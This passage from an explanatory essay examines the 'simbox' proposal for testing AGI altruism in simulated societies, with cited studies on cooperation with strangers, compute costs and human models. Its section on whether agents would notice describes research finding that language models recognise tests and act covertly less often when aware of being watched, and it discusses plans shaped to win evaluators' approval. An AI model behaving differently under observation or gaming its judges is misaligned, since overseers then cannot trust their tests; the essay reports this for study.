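| Help anyone who has wants of their own | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Weak villagers expose only the first rule. To tell the other two apart, developers would have to vary the inhabitants' bodies, languages and customs from one world to the next, much as researchers varied the practice partners in Overcooked. A rule based on any one appearance would then fail somewhere in training. But developers can vary only the features they think of. If all the simulated beings think about as fast as the agent does, it might learn to disregard anything much slower, and real people may be very slow compared with an AGI.

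Inspecting the agents' internals could help with features that nobody thought to vary. If developers could find the circuit that makes an agent help, they could check whether it responds to a stranger's need or to the prospect of repayment. Cannell expects the agents to have an inner monologue that judges can read. The Bayesian Investor reviewer is unsure that this monologue would translate easily into English, and Byrnes notes that his own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean something only to him.

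Cannell's plan also avoids part of the transfer problem, because a simbox mainly tests designs rather than individual agents. Once a design had produced altruistic agents in many simulated worlds, developers would train a new agent of that design in the real world. It could learn about people from the start, so it wouldn't have to extend its concern from simulated villagers to real people. But the developers would have to assume that the design works as well in the real world as in simulation, and the crude detector might connect to something different there.

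### Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Nobody in this debate reports having trained an agent in a simbox and then tested how it treats people. In the closest experiments, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of agents in a range of games and then placed them among agents they had never met. In one game, players pick apples that grow only if somebody takes the time to clean a river, so each player does best if the others do the cleaning. Across more than 80 tests with unfamiliar agents, the researchers found weaknesses that had not shown up in training.

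As in Overcooked, agents that did well with familiar partners did not always do well with strangers. The tests are a weaker measure of whether agents care about others, because Melting Pot scores the tested agents by their own average reward, so an agent that lets generous strangers clean the river can score well.

Later tests used agents built on language models, which have general knowledge of social life, but that knowledge has not solved the problem. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which such agents faced unfamiliar situations, from negotiations to collective action problems. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The contest rewarded mutual gains, so it too provides little evidence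 of how an agent treats somebody who has nothing to offer.

### Realism and cost

Cannell argues that a simbox need not add much computation to the development of an AGI. Developers have to train many trial versions in any case. If they need 20 training runs, for example, they could do all 20 in simulation and add one in the real world, which is only 5% more runs. The scenery takes little computation compared with the minds, because the program has to simulate only what some agent is observing.

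Memory is the main constraint. Cannell estimates that a mind the size of a human brain needs about 10 terabytes for what it has learned and up to 0.1 terabytes for what it is currently thinking. A hundred separate minds would need about 1,000 terabytes. If they shared everything they had learned, they would need only about 20, made up of 10 for the shared learning and up to 0.1 for each mind's current thoughts. He therefore expects a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors to run between 100 and 1,000 agents at the speed of human thought or faster, if they share most of their knowledge and skills.

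Such agents would be near-copies of each other, and an agent that is kind to its copies may not be kind to anyone else. Cannell's solution is to put the copies in different worlds, so each world would have fewer full minds and simpler characters would make up the rest of the population. A commenter on the Bayesian Investor review objects that the test is useful only if the other inhabitants are intelligent and human-like, and that nobody will be able to make such beings without first copying human minds into computers.

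The reviewer worries more about the number of inhabitants. A small village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but showing how an agent treats outsiders would take a larger society. The size of the world matters too, because an agent with few resources may be less ambitious than it would be in our world. In a world that seems vast, it might try to build a computer the size of a planet, which the simulation could not run. The reviewer thinks the approach will most likely fail, either because simboxes are too expensive to compete with other methods or because developers release an AGI after too little testing.

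### Whether agents would notice

Cannell argues that the agents would remain unaware they were in a simulation because they would have no word for computation, and their senses would have developed in the simulated world, so it would seem as real to them as ours does to us. He compares them to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best have become another Plato.

Language models don't meet this condition, because they have read much of the internet, including descriptions of AI tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored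 0.92. The models recognised tests better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task, as happens in a simulated society.

Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research, models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

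These findings are a strong reason not to trust a moral test in which ordinary language models play the villagers' neighbour or ruler. They don't refute Cannell's claim, because all of the models had learned about computers in training. But to meet his condition, developers would have to give up the human writing that makes current models so capable and train the agents only on text from the simulated world. The reviewer asks how much fiction careful authors would have to write for that.

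### The case for avoiding human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, recommend more research on AI systems that do not model people. They define a human model as anything in a system that predicts or imitates human preferences, approval or behaviour. By this definition, almost every stand-in that developers use in training is a human model.

Their main argument is that human approval is weaker evidence of a good plan when an AI has used a model of what people approve of to make it. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and experts inspect the plan and approve of it. If the AI knows about transport but has no model of people, the experts' approval is good evidence that the plan is sound. If it designed the plan using a model of what people approve of, the plan may be good or may only suit the experts' way of judging plans, and the experts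 can't tell which from their own approval. Wen and colleagues later observed this effect in their experiments.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a detailed model of a person could itself be an agent inside the system. A simbox would create such agents on purpose. Cannell accepts that they might deserve moral concern. He suggests avoiding or faking their suffering where possible, and storing them so they can live again later.

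The main objections to avoiding human models are practical, and Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several of them. An AI tutor or customer-service agent cannot do its job without predicting people. Even an engineering system may learn a lot about people if its training data includes human writing. If a system has no model of what people want, its developers also have to specify every requirement themselves, and the system might meet those requirements but still do harm in ways nobody had thought to forbid. Kumar and Garrabrant's advice is therefore easiest to follow for narrow technical tasks with results that people can measure, such as the strength of a material.

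A simbox keeps some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, because its agents learn about each other and never about the judges. The final training run would remove much of that independence, because the new agent would learn about real people and could begin to predict what they approve of.
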